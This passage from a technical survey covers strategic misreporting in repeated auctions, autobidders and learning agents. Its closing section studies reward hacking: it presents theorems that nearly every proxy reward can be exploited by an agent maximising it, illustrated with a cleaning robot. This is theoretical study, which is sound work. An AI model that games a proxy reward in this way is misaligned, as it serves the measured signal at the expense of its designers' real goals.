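Now suppose he bids $\alpha v$ whenever his value is $v$, for some fraction $\alpha$. His bids are uniform between 0 and $\alpha$, so a reserve of $r$ appears to sell with probability $1-r/\alpha$. The seller maximises $r(1-r/\alpha)$ and sets a reserve of $\alpha/2$. The bidder still buys exactly when his value is at least 1/2, but he now pays only $\alpha/2$:

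$$\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(v-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)dv=\tfrac38-\tfrac{\alpha}{4}.$$

If the bidder bids half his value, the reserve falls to 1/4 and his surplus doubles to 1/4. The seller's revenue is $\alpha/4$ when he bids a fraction $\alpha$ of his value, so it falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and his gain equals her loss. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, his surplus approaches 3/8. He does even better by bidding the same tiny amount whatever his value, because the seller then accepts that amount. He buys every time and gets a surplus of almost 1/2 on average.

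The trick requires some patience. If the seller updates the reserve once a month and starts at 1/2, a bidder who halves his bids buys nothing in the first month and gives up a surplus of 1/8 per auction. From the second month on, he gains 1/8 per auction. Let $\gamma$ be the worth to him today of one unit of surplus next month. Over an unlimited future, halving is profitable if $\gamma/(1-\gamma)>1$, that is, if $\gamma>1/2$, and few companies discount the next month by as much as half.

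### Competition, and a better lie

Rivals make low bids costly, because the bidder loses auctions he would have liked to win. Consider a second-price auction in which each bidder has a personal reserve. The highest bidder wins if he clears his own reserve, and pays that reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger. Suppose there is one truthful rival with values uniform between 0 and 1. A bid of $\alpha v$ beats the rival with probability $\alpha v$, and if it clears the reserve of $\alpha/2$, the expected payment is $(\alpha^2v^2+\alpha^2/4)/2$. The bidder's average surplus is therefore

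$$\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(\alpha v^2-\frac{\alpha^2v^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^2}{8}\right)dv=\frac{7\alpha-5\alpha^2}{24}.$$

Against one truthful rival, bidding truthfully gives the bidder an expected payoff of 1/12, or 0.083. Bidding half the true value raises the payoff to 0.094, and bidding the best fraction, $\alpha=0.7$, raises it to 0.102. Against two truthful rivals, bidding half the true value leaves the bidder worse off than bidding truthfully.

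Scaling down every bid is a crude misreport, however. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Thresholding at the monopoly price*, found one that survives competition. For values uniform between 0 and 1, the bidder tells the truth above the monopoly price of 1/2. Below it, he bids

$$\frac{1}{4(1-v)},$$

which is never less than his value. At a value of 0 he bids 0.25, and at a value of 0.2 he bids about 0.31. For any reserve $r$ between 1/4 and 1/2, his bid now clears the reserve with probability $1/(4r)$. The seller earns $r\times 1/(4r)=1/4$ from a lone bidder wherever she puts the reserve in that range. If she chooses the lowest of these equally good reserves, it falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A slightly altered strategy gives her a strict reason to do so.

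A lone bidder who uses this strategy buys every time at 1/4 and gets an average surplus of 1/4. Halving his bids would give him the same surplus, but with this strategy the seller still earns 1/4. The extra surplus comes from items that would have gone unsold under the higher reserve. The bidder loses money when his value is below 1/4 but more than recovers these losses in the other auctions.

Nedelec and colleagues compare these strategies against truthful rivals, with all values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table shows the bidder's average surplus and how much it differs from the surplus under truthful bidding.

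| Truthful rivals | Truthful bidding | Half the value | Thresholding at the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 (+100%) | 0.250 (+100%) |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.094 (+13%) | 0.132 (+57%) |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.036 (−37%) | 0.076 (+33%) |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.015 (−63%) | 0.048 (+20%) |

A bidder can use thresholding if he knows the distribution of his own values and the kind of auction the seller runs. He needs no information about rivals, which matters because advertising platforms disclose little. If he also knows how the highest rival bid is distributed, he can choose a better threshold. Against a single rival whose bids are uniformly distributed, his best threshold is about 0.8, and he bids truthfully only when his value is above it. This raises his surplus to 0.147, which is 76% more than he would get from truthful bidding. The gains depend on the distribution of his values. For one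 log-normal distribution, a type often used to model advertisers' values, Nedelec and colleagues find that thresholding at the monopoly price raises surplus by 29.5%.

### Finding the strategy by gradient descent

Thresholding came from a mathematical argument about one kind of auction. In *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019) instead used an optimizer to search for the misreport. They assumed that one bidder is strategic and that the seller knows that bidder's bid distribution exactly and sets the reserve price that maximizes revenue from it. The optimizer adjusts the function from values to bids to increase the bidder's long-run surplus.

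Nedelec and colleagues' first attempt got stuck because the bidder's surplus can jump. The seller's revenue may have two peaks of nearly equal height at different reserves, so a tiny change in the bids can make her switch from one reserve to the other. In one case, the lowest value at which the bidder could buy jumped from 0.18 to 0.58, and his surplus dropped from 0.14 to 0.09. The researchers replaced the objective with a smoother one that has the same solutions, and trained a small neural network on it. The learned strategies did much better than truthful bidding in several kinds of auction, and the researchers proved them optimal for Myerson's revenue-maximising auction.

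This optimizer requires more information than thresholding does. It uses the distribution of the highest rival bid, which a bidder would have to learn from experience. The bidder must also know how the seller computes reserves, because training takes place in simulation.

Sellers can also exploit bidders who learn, as Braverman and colleagues showed for common no-regret algorithms. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) offers bidders a defence using algorithms that learn what share of a bidder's values to assign to each bid and never give a higher value a lower bid. If all bidders learn this way, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of Myerson's auction only by an amount that shrinks to zero over time.

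### When every bidder manipulates

The gains described so far went to one strategic bidder among truthful ones. *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?* (Tang and Zeng, 2016) analyzes the case where every bidder manipulates. In its model, each bidder commits to a fake distribution and bids as though his values came from it. The seller treats the fake distributions as real and runs the optimal auction for them.

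That auction is Myerson's, which converts each bid $b$ into a virtual value,

$$b-\frac{1-F(b)}{f(b)},$$

where $F$ and $f$ are the cumulative distribution and density of that buyer's bids. The highest positive virtual value wins. For a truthful buyer with values uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual value of $v$ is $2v-1$, which is negative half the time. Suppose his only rival always bids the same tiny amount. The seller has no uncertainty about this rival, so his virtual value equals his bid and is always slightly positive. He wins about half the time, pays almost nothing, and gets an average surplus of 1/4, compared with 1/12 from truthful bidding.

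If both buyers manipulate, there is an equilibrium in which each bids $1/4+v/4$, which makes his values appear uniform between 1/4 and 1/2. Each buyer's surplus doubles from 1/12 to 1/6, and the seller's revenue falls from 5/12 to 1/3. Tang and Zeng prove that, for any true distributions of values, this game is strategically equivalent to an ordinary first-price auction.

A similar result holds for the second-price auction with a monopoly reserve estimated from bids, when the buyers' true values are independent draws from one regular distribution, meaning one whose virtual value rises with the value. If buyers can fake only regular distributions, the seller earns exactly as much in the symmetric equilibrium as she would with no reserve. For example, when two buyers have values uniform on $[0,1]$, a buyer with value $v$ bids truthfully if $v$ is above 3/4 and bids $3/(16(1-v))$ if it is below,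 which is a version of thresholding with a higher threshold. If buyers can fake any distribution, no symmetric equilibrium exists.

Buyers need to know a lot to calculate these equilibria. Tang and Zeng assume that buyers know each other's true distributions, and suggest that in practice buyers might reach the same equilibria by learning gradually. They don't model this learning, so their result describes where bidding could settle but not how quickly it would get there.

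### What the seller can do

A seller could try to limit each bidder's influence on the price that bidder faces. In the Yahoo experiment, Ostrovsky and Schwarz left out the highest bid from each auction when they estimated values. Sellers can also pool bids from different kinds of advertising space, though Kanoria and Nazerzadeh warn that this may make the estimates inaccurate and result in a poor reserve price. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* (2020) studies how far a bidder can lower a reserve price estimated from a sample that includes his bids. A bidder has less to gain from strategic bidding when this effect is small.

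Another option is to set each bidder's reserve entirely from his rivals' bids. This removes his influence over his own reserve, but it works well only if the rivals' values are similar to his. It fails for a dominant buyer who values the items far more than anyone else does.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose a rule that adjusts the reserve price in response to bids but gives bidders little reason to hide their values. The items are either all of a high type or all of a low type, and the seller doesn't know which. Each bidder's value is a random draw that depends on the type and stays the same in every round. The reserve rises permanently once any bid exceeds a threshold. A bidder with a high value can delay the rise by underbidding, but only until a rival bids above the threshold. With enough competition and sufficiently different types, the rule earns close to the maximum possible revenue.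 In their examples, it earns up to 23% more than the best fixed reserve.

Their rule is approximately incentive compatible. If the other bidders are truthful, a bidder can gain at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ per round by lying, on average over the rivals' values. This is a weakened form of Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), and it relies on bidders ignoring small gains. The guarantee also requires competition, so it wouldn't protect a seller who faces a single bidder, as in the earlier example.

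Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, protect the seller with secrecy and randomness. Buyers return repeatedly and submit sealed bids. With probability $\varepsilon$, the seller uses a random price, and with a separate probability $\rho$, she uses the round's bid for learning. A bid that differs from the true value by $d$ loses the buyer $d^2/2$ on average when the price is random, because he misses good purchases or makes bad ones. It can affect later prices only if the seller learns from that round. If a buyer discounts each further round by a factor $\gamma$, his future gain is at most $2\rho\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Ignoring the rounding of bids, a misreport can pay only if

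$$\frac{\varepsilon d^2}{2}\le\frac{2\rho\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

A small enough $\rho$ therefore keeps every bid close to the buyer's true value in every Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no buyer gains by changing only their own. The result holds for any sequence of true values fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on a test distribution.

The drawback is that the seller learns slowly. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the paper's formula for $\rho$ has the seller learn from about one round in 18 million. Real bidders are also far more patient than $\gamma=0.9$ implies. On a platform with a million auctions a day, a discount factor of 0.9 per auction would make surplus ten seconds away almost worthless. Kareem Amin and colleagues showed in 2013 that if bidders don't discount future surplus, no algorithm can guarantee that the seller's revenue per round approaches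 that of the best fixed price.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a seller who sets prices from features that buyers report about themselves. If she takes the reports at face value, buyers adapt their misreports to her pricing rule. Her total loss then grows in proportion to the number of sales, so more data doesn't reduce her average loss per sale. She can reduce the total to the order of the square root of the number of sales by first collecting data with prices that ignore the features, then switching to a rule that anticipates misreports. But she has to either know what misreporting costs the buyers or track the same buyers across both phases.

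### Asking for the distribution

The seller could ask buyers for their value distributions instead of inferring them. In *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms*, Deng, Guan and colleagues (2025) design auctions in which buyers gain most, on average, by reporting their true distributions. Each buyer reports a distribution before learning his value and commits to bids that follow it. The seller then runs a second-price auction with an entry fee for each buyer, calculated from the other buyers' reports. If a buyer's expected surplus is below his fee, the seller excludes him but still counts his bid when calculating the others' results. Since a buyer can't affect his own fee, he has no reason to lie about his distribution.

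When all buyers share one unknown distribution, the seller can collect the entire surplus. With two buyers whose values are uniform on [0, 1], each expects a surplus of 1/6 from a second-price auction, so the seller can charge each a fee of 1/6. The two fees plus the auction's expected revenue of 1/3 total 2/3, which equals the expected higher value and is therefore the most the sale can be worth on average.

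The guarantee is much weaker when distributions differ. For $n$ buyers and any $K\ge1$, Deng and colleagues' mechanism earns at least the smaller of

$$\frac{\text{average highest value}}{24(K+\log_2 n)}\quad\text{and}\quad 2^K\times\text{second-price revenue}.$$

With two buyers and $K=1$, the guarantee is 1/48 of the average highest value or twice the second-price revenue, whichever is less. The paper proves that no truthful mechanism of this kind can improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor. The truthfulness result also covers only a single buyer deviating alone. Two buyers who both report low distributions might reduce each other's fees.

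### Doing without the distribution

Finally, the seller can use a prior-free rule, which does not use past bids. In a second-price auction without a reserve, today's bid has no effect on tomorrow's price, so the original DSIC guarantee extends to repeated auctions. Deng and colleagues cite a result that this auction earns at least $(n-1)/n$ of the maximum revenue for $n$ bidders with the same regular distribution. For two uniform bidders it earns 1/3, or 80% of the 5/12 that Myerson's auction would earn from truthful bidders. But if both bidders manipulate as Tang and Zeng predict, Myerson's auction also earns 1/3, so the seller loses no revenue by using the prior-free rule.

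The seller can lose far more revenue when bidders differ. If one bidder's value is always close to 100 and his only rival's is close to 1, a second-price auction earns about 1, while adding a reserve just below 100 would earn almost 100. No prior-free rule can guarantee a fixed share of the maximum revenue in all such cases. A learned reserve is worth most to the seller here, but she would have to learn it almost entirely from the bids of the one buyer who gains by lowering it.

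## Autobidding agents and the people who instruct them

A second-price auction without a learned reserve remains DSIC over many rounds if nobody's bid today changes how rivals bid tomorrow. In online advertising that condition often fails, because software places the bids and keeps adjusting them to what other bidders do. The advertiser only gives the software an instruction, and a truthful instruction may not be her best one even if every auction is truthful.

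### From an instruction to bids

An autobidder is software that bids in many auctions for an advertiser who gives it only a goal, such as a budget or a target return. Advertisers once set fixed bids by hand. As *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) notes, a poorly chosen bid could use up the budget early or leave much of it unspent. Today an advertiser might report a budget of 1,000 dollars a day, or a target cost per acquisition of 10 dollars, which is the most she will pay per sale on average.

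The software turns that number into bids for individual queries, where a query is one search or page view with room for an ad. Let $v_q$ be the value of query $q$ to the advertiser, such as the expected number of sales, and let $p_q$ be its price. Let $x_q$ be 1 if the autobidder wins the query and 0 if it doesn't. The autobidder's task, as Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024) formulate it in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, is then

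$$\text{maximise } \sum_q x_q v_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_q x_q p_q \le B + T\sum_q x_q v_q.$$

An advertiser with a budget $B$ has $T = 0$, and one with a target cost $T$ has $B = 0$.

In a second-price auction, the price of a query depends only on the rivals' bids. If those bids stay fixed, the autobidder should buy the queries with the most value per dollar until it reaches the limit. It can do this with a single multiplier $\mu$, because bidding $\mu v_q$ on every query wins exactly those that cost less than $\mu$ per unit of value. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) describes such multipliers as a dominant method. *PlatformBid* (2026) reports that real platforms typically adjust their bidding parameters at coarse intervals, such as every 30 minutes.

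Suppose the target is 10 dollars per sale, and one query brings a sale for 2 dollars and another for 15. The autobidder buys both, since the average cost is 8.50. To win the second, it has to bid more than 15 dollars for a sale the advertiser values at 10. The usual proof that second-price auctions are truthful doesn't apply to this advertiser, because it assumes a bidder who maximizes surplus in each auction separately.

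### A smaller budget that wins more

The usual proof also holds the rivals' bids fixed. But if an advertiser changes her instruction, her autobidder bids differently, which changes the prices that the rivals' autobidders face and leads them to change their bids too.

Alimohammadi and colleagues model this as a two-stage game. Each advertiser first reports a limit, which is either a budget or a target. The autobidders then reach an equilibrium, in which none can win more value within its limit by changing only its own bids. An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible (AIC) if an advertiser always does at least as well by reporting its true limit as by reporting any other, whichever equilibrium follows.

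In one of their examples, two advertisers compete for four queries in second-price auctions. Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20, Advertiser 2 has a budget of 49, and each autobidder uses one multiplier.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both report truthfully, multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91 form an equilibrium. Advertiser 1 wins queries 1 and 2 for 19.11 and gets a value of 42.1. Query 3 would cost her another 22.75, which she can't afford.

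If she reports a budget of 10 instead, that outcome is no longer stable. She can pay for queries 1 and 2 only if her rival's multiplier is below 0.48. To keep query 3 at such a low multiplier, he needs hers to be below 0.40. But then he can afford query 2 as well, so his autobidder will buy it. Multipliers of 1 and 0.217 give a different equilibrium, in which she wins queries 1, 2 and 3 for 10. By halving her reported budget, she can raise her value from 42.1 to 72.1 and spend about half as much.

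This is enough to show that the second-price auction is not AIC, but the lower budget does not guarantee her the better result. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the second outcome as the only equilibrium at the lower budget, but their conditions also allow multipliers of 0.54 and 1.107, with which she wins only query 1. Uniqueness would therefore require another restriction.

### Which auctions pass the test

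Alimohammadi and colleagues obtain the following results for advertisers with budgets or target costs.

| Auction used for each query | How autobidders may bid | AIC? |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Freely | No |
| First-price | Freely | No |
| Any truthful auction that treats bidders alike and ignores the overall scale of bids, even if randomised | Freely | No |
| First-price | One multiplier for all queries | Yes |

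The first-price auction passes only because its autobidders bid worse than they could. An autobidder that applies one multiplier to every query might bid 8 where the best rival bid is 1, and the advertiser would then pay 8. She could avoid this by splitting her campaign in two and giving the part with weak competition a lower target. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers may find such ways around the single-multiplier rule, and their definition doesn't cover these workarounds.

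To find out when the other formats fail, they study two advertisers and a very large number of small queries. Let $r$ be the second advertiser's multiplier divided by the first's. Advertiser 1 wins the queries that are worth at least $r$ times as much to her as to her rival, so a lower $r$ means that she wins more. If both spend their whole budgets, then

$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = r \cdot \frac{\text{value to Advertiser 2 of the queries that Advertiser 1 wins}}{\text{value to Advertiser 1 of the queries that Advertiser 2 wins}}.$$

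When $r$ rises, Advertiser 1 loses queries and the fraction falls. If many queries are near the cutoff, the fraction falls faster than $r$ rises. A larger budget then goes with a lower cutoff and more queries, as one would expect. But if hardly any queries are near the cutoff, the fraction barely changes and the right-hand side rises with $r$. A larger budget can then go with a higher cutoff and fewer queries.

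Misreporting requires a gap in the range of relative values. Alimohammadi and colleagues give a condition that rules out such gaps, and conclude that the failures involve unusual valuations. Their counterexample for the first-price auction has budgets in a ratio of 1,200 to 1. Advertisers have little reason to misreport if their values are well aligned and competition is intense on every query.

### Several outcomes from the same instructions

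The AIC test compares the worst outcome of a truthful report with the best outcome of a misreport. In *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Liaw and Zhu (2025) argue that this is too strict and propose two alternatives for advertisers with target costs. A risk-averse advertiser compares the worst outcome of each report, while an optimistic one compares the best. Liaw and Zhu consider only reports below the true target, since a higher one could make the advertiser overspend.

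The second-price auction passes both tests if autobidders can bid freely. If each must use a single multiplier, the proof covers only two advertisers. The proof for free bidding constructs equilibria in which winners bid so high that nobody can outbid them. Bidding this high costs the winners nothing extra, because winners pay the second-highest bid.

The four-query example has similar extremes, though with budgets instead of targets. Whether Advertiser 1 reports 10 or 20, she gets nothing when the multipliers are 0.5 and 21, and everything when they are 30 and 0.05. Her worst and best outcomes are therefore the same for both reports, but this offers little reassurance if the autobidders never reach such extremes in practice.

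*Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) shows how widely outcomes can vary in second-price markets where each advertiser requires her total spending to be no more than the total value she wins. In one example, the first of two items is worth 2 to Ada and 1 to Bea, and the second is worth 1 to Ada and 2 to Bea. If both have bid multipliers of 2, each wins her favourite item and pays 2 for it. If Ada's multiplier is 2.5 and Bea's is 1, Ada wins both items and pays 3, exactly what they are worth to her. Swapping these multipliers gives another equilibrium, in which Bea wins both items. Ada can therefore receive a value of 3, 2 or 0 from the same instruction.

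Li and Tang then generated markets from several random processes and computed their equilibria. An advertiser's best and worst outcomes often differed widely, and she fairly often won nothing in one equilibrium and a significant amount in another. The gap seemed to narrow in markets with more competition, but large, realistic markets were sensitive to small changes in the values.

They also construct a market with four main advertisers in which one of them gains by lowering her target cost. Her autobidder lowers its bids, and two others lower theirs almost in step. This reduces the prices a fourth advertiser pays, so his autobidder bids more on other items. The two others now pay more for those items and have to spend less elsewhere. One of them gives up part of an item he shared with the first advertiser, who ends up with more of it.

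An advertiser would find this hard to plan in general. Li and Tang prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every market. Like the NP-hardness of manipulating some voting rules, this result concerns the worst case. She may not need to compute anything if she can try a different target next week and compare results.

In their model, first-price auctions avoid most of these problems. The platform gives each item to the advertiser with the highest target-adjusted value and charges her that amount. The outcome is unique, and reporting the true target is a dominant strategy. This agrees with the result of Alimohammadi and colleagues for first-price auctions with a single multiplier, and it depends on a similar restriction on bidding.

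### When users exaggerate to their own agents

Users can also gain by misreporting when there is only one item, no budget and no target. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows this for two users who each tell a learning agent what an item is worth to them. The agents then compete in a long series of second-price auctions for identical items.

The agents use an algorithm called multiplicative weights, which keeps regret low. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible bid up to its user's declared value and chooses each bid with probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, the weights of bids that would have earned more grow relative to the rest.

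Suppose the declared values are 1 and 0.5. At first, both agents bid almost uniformly over their ranges. The high-value agent soon learns that only bids above 0.5 always win, so it stops making lower ones. The other agent then loses and earns zero whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing before it has learned to bid 0.5, and its bids remain spread between 0 and 0.5. In the simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have paid under truthful bidding.

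A user with a lower value can take advantage of this. If the item is worth 0.4 to him and 0.5 to his rival, he loses almost every auction when he declares his value truthfully. If he declares 1 instead, his agent wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, which leaves him an average surplus of about 0.13. But a user with a value of 0.5 who faces a rival declaring 1 wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because he would have to pay about 0.5 or more on average to win.

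The users are therefore playing a game of their own, in which each chooses which value to declare. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other declares any value below a limit that is less than twice the first user's true value. The seller can no longer tell from the outcome which user values the item more.

First-price auctions again do better for a single item. If the agents' bidding settles into a stable pattern, the user who declares the higher value wins and pays about the lower declared value. For the users, this is a second-price auction, so they have no reason to lie to their agents. But the result doesn't extend to a first-price auction for two ad slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks. In simulations with two users whose true value is 1, the seller received 31% of the total value when both users declared their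 value truthfully, but only 11% in the equilibrium of the users' game.

In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan show that the problem isn't specific to auctions. Two firms each tell a learning agent their production cost, and the agents choose how much to produce. If both firms have a cost of 1/2 and report it truthfully, each earns 1/36. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. If both firms manipulate, each claims 2/5 and earns only 1/50.

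### Rare exceptions or the wrong unit

These failures are consistent with the DSIC guarantee for a single second-price auction, which has no rare exceptions for an optimizer to find. But the guarantee covers only one auction with rival bids held fixed, while the advertiser's decision affects a whole campaign and the rivals' responses to it.

Kolumbus and Nisan's case is clearly of this kind, because the opportunity is common. If a user declares an arbitrarily high value, his rival's bids stay almost uniform between 0 and the rival's value, so the average price is about half that value. The user with the lower value therefore gains if his value is more than half his rival's. When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, about half of all pairs meet this condition.

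The failures that Alimohammadi and colleagues find also arise because the guarantee covers only one auction, but they require unusual values as well. An advertiser who can choose which queries to target may be able to create the gaps that make misreporting profitable, which would be steering. No experiment in this section tests this, and most of the evidence concerns guarantees that cover the wrong unit rather than searches for rare profiles.

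There is little field evidence on whether advertisers mislead their bidding software. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* cites a 2019 evaluation on real-world data that found very little incentive for advertisers to misreport their values or budgets. The same paper discusses first-price auctions with multipliers, where theory also predicts truthful reports, so the finding may not carry over to other formats. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes considerable evidence that bids in frequent ad auctions move in cycles and look algorithmic. This supports the assumption that bidders learn, but it doesn't show that advertisers mislead their software.

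Platforms would also struggle to measure the problem with an ordinary A/B test, which gives two groups different treatments and compares the results. Li and Tang simulated second-price markets and found that such tests are biased in unpredictable ways, because both groups' autobidders respond to the same price changes.

### Making truthful instructions pay

In Kolumbus and Nisan's auction, the losing agent stops learning because all its bids earn the same. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) propose making the auction strictly truthful, so that any bid other than the agent's true value earns less than bidding that value, whatever the rivals bid.

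The platform can do this by adding a little randomness. Suppose it usually runs a second-price auction, but occasionally picks one bidder at random and offers him the item at a random price between 0 and 1. He buys if his bid is at least that price. As with Huh and Kandasamy's random prices, a false bid on average costs him money in each such offer. Even an agent that always loses the ordinary auctions gets feedback that favours truthful bids.

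Aggarwal and colleagues prove that agents using mean-based algorithms learn to bid their declared values in any strictly truthful auction. These algorithms, which include multiplicative weights, almost never choose an action whose past total payoff is clearly below another's. A user's gain from misleading his own agent then shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows. The platform can make the random part as small as it likes in the long run, so the auction ends up close to the original one.

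Randomness lowers the seller's revenue, because the item sometimes goes to a bidder with a low value or to nobody. A seller who uses the same auction for all $T$ rounds loses revenue of order $T^{3/4}$, compared with a second-price auction among truthful bidders. If she starts with a strictly truthful auction and switches to a second-price auction at a time fixed in advance, she loses only order $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million auctions, these losses are about 32,000 and 1,000 times the highest possible value, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

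The platform may not need to add randomness if the market already has enough. When bidders' values change from round to round, a bidder who usually loses could sometimes win, which gives their agent a reason to learn truthful bids. In many deterministic truthful auctions, the losing agent also learns to bid truthfully if it adjusts much faster than the winning agent, but not if both adjust at the same speed.

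These results apply to users who want the largest surplus. They don't show what happens when users have budgets or target costs. The negative result of Alimohammadi and colleagues covers randomised truthful auctions only if multiplying all bids by the same number leaves the winner unchanged, which isn't true of auctions with random prices between 0 and 1.

A platform can also change the bidding algorithm instead of the auction. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) does this for repeated first-price auctions, using gradient ascent to adjust how often the buyer makes each bid. After each auction, the algorithm takes a small step from its current strategy, and if the step leads outside the permitted range, it moves back to the nearest permitted strategy. A closely related method keeps adding up all past steps, even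 those that lead outside the range. That makes it mean-based, and both buyers and sellers can manipulate it.

With the new algorithm, a buyer's total gain from misreporting her values over $T$ auctions is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, so her average gain per auction approaches zero as $T$ grows. This holds even if the competing bids respond to earlier ones. When several buyers learn at once, Kumar and colleagues state the guarantee in hindsight, which doesn't obviously cover how rivals' agents would have reacted to a different report, and that reaction produces the gain in Kolumbus and Nisan's example.

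### Sellers and rivals who exploit learning bidders

A truthful user can still lose money if somebody else exploits his agent. The seller in Braverman and colleagues' paper does this by giving items away at first and charging high prices later. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm prevents this when the buyer's values are independent draws from one distribution. The seller's total revenue then can't exceed what the best fixed reserve price would bring by more than order $\sqrt{T}$.

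Rival bidders may also exploit a learner. In *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, Rubinstein and Zhao (2024) study a strategic bidder who faces a mean-based learner. If the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, the rival can do no better in the long run than by committing to a fixed bidding strategy. If the value is private and changes each round, the rival can sometimes earn much more than that. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) considers a seller who tells the learner the highest competing bid after each loss, but may inflate it with a fake bid. A learner who trusts these reports will overestimate the competition.

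A seller can also exploit an advertiser whose private value never changes. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) describes a simple version. Suppose the seller knows that an advertiser values an item at either 4 or 10. She sets a reserve of 7 for a while and watches whether the advertiser's agent learns to buy. If it does, she raises the reserve to just below 10, and if it doesn't, she lowers it to just below 4. The agent learns to buy at the new price because a tiny surplus is better than none, and the seller collects almost the whole value from then on.

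Okumura proves that every algorithm with vanishing learning regret is vulnerable to this kind of seller. He proposes an algorithm that first explores without using the advertiser's value, then keeps checking whether later prices are consistent with its early observations. If they suggest that the seller is adapting to the advertiser, the algorithm stops buying permanently. A seller who knows this earns more in the long run by keeping her prices stable.

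## Reward functions that are accurate on average

An advertiser can describe her goal to an autobidder with one number, but the designer of a reinforcement learning agent usually needs a reward for every situation the agent might meet. She can check that reward in only some of them. Her proxy reward may closely match the true reward on average in the data she checks, which is the test distribution here, yet be badly wrong about behaviour that is rare in that data. An agent trained to maximise the proxy has a reason to seek out that behaviour, and it can move away from the test distribution with every action.

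### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are almost unavoidable when the agent can choose its actions at random. Over all such stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same, or if both rank all policies identically. Their short statement of the theorem omits the second case because such a proxy is equivalent to the true reward.

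The proof uses visit counts. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected total reward is then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

which is linear in the visit counts. If we treat a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point, each reward has a single direction in which it rises fastest, and this direction is the same everywhere. Suppose the true reward rises fastest along the unit vector $u$ and the proxy along a different unit vector $w$. A small step along $w - u$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. An agent that can adjust all its action probabilities slightly can take such a step. The harder part of the proof shows that these adjustments really do move the visit counts in every direction the environment allows.

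A proxy that rewards the cleaning robot only for the attic and the bedroom was safe when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't, but it is no longer safe if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, it earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. If it always cleans the attic and nothing else, it earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Switching to the attic-only plan therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.9.

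Skalse and colleagues show that the designer cannot escape the problem by considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

According to an earlier theorem, every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof changes the true reward gradually until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, and a tie does not count as a reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from that theorem, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for instance, a proxy that isn't constant either ranks them correctly or reverses them.

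The exception for finite sets is of limited use to a designer because the method starts from the true reward, which she doesn't know. Suppose her proxy gives the robot a reward of 1 for each room, and the robot again makes only yes-or-no choices. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though their true values add up to only 2.5.

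A similar problem arises when the reward is right but the agent plans with an imperfect model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on large policy sets, two models that rank policies differently will almost always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Total reward is not linear in the model's transition probabilities, so the proof differs from the one for reward functions, and the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy reward on finite policy sets do not guarantee the same for models.

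### A comparison with Gibbard–Satterthwaite

Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this theorem rules out a perfect design over a rich domain but has exceptions on restricted domains. Both theorems prove that an exploit exists without establishing how common exploits are or whether anyone will find one.

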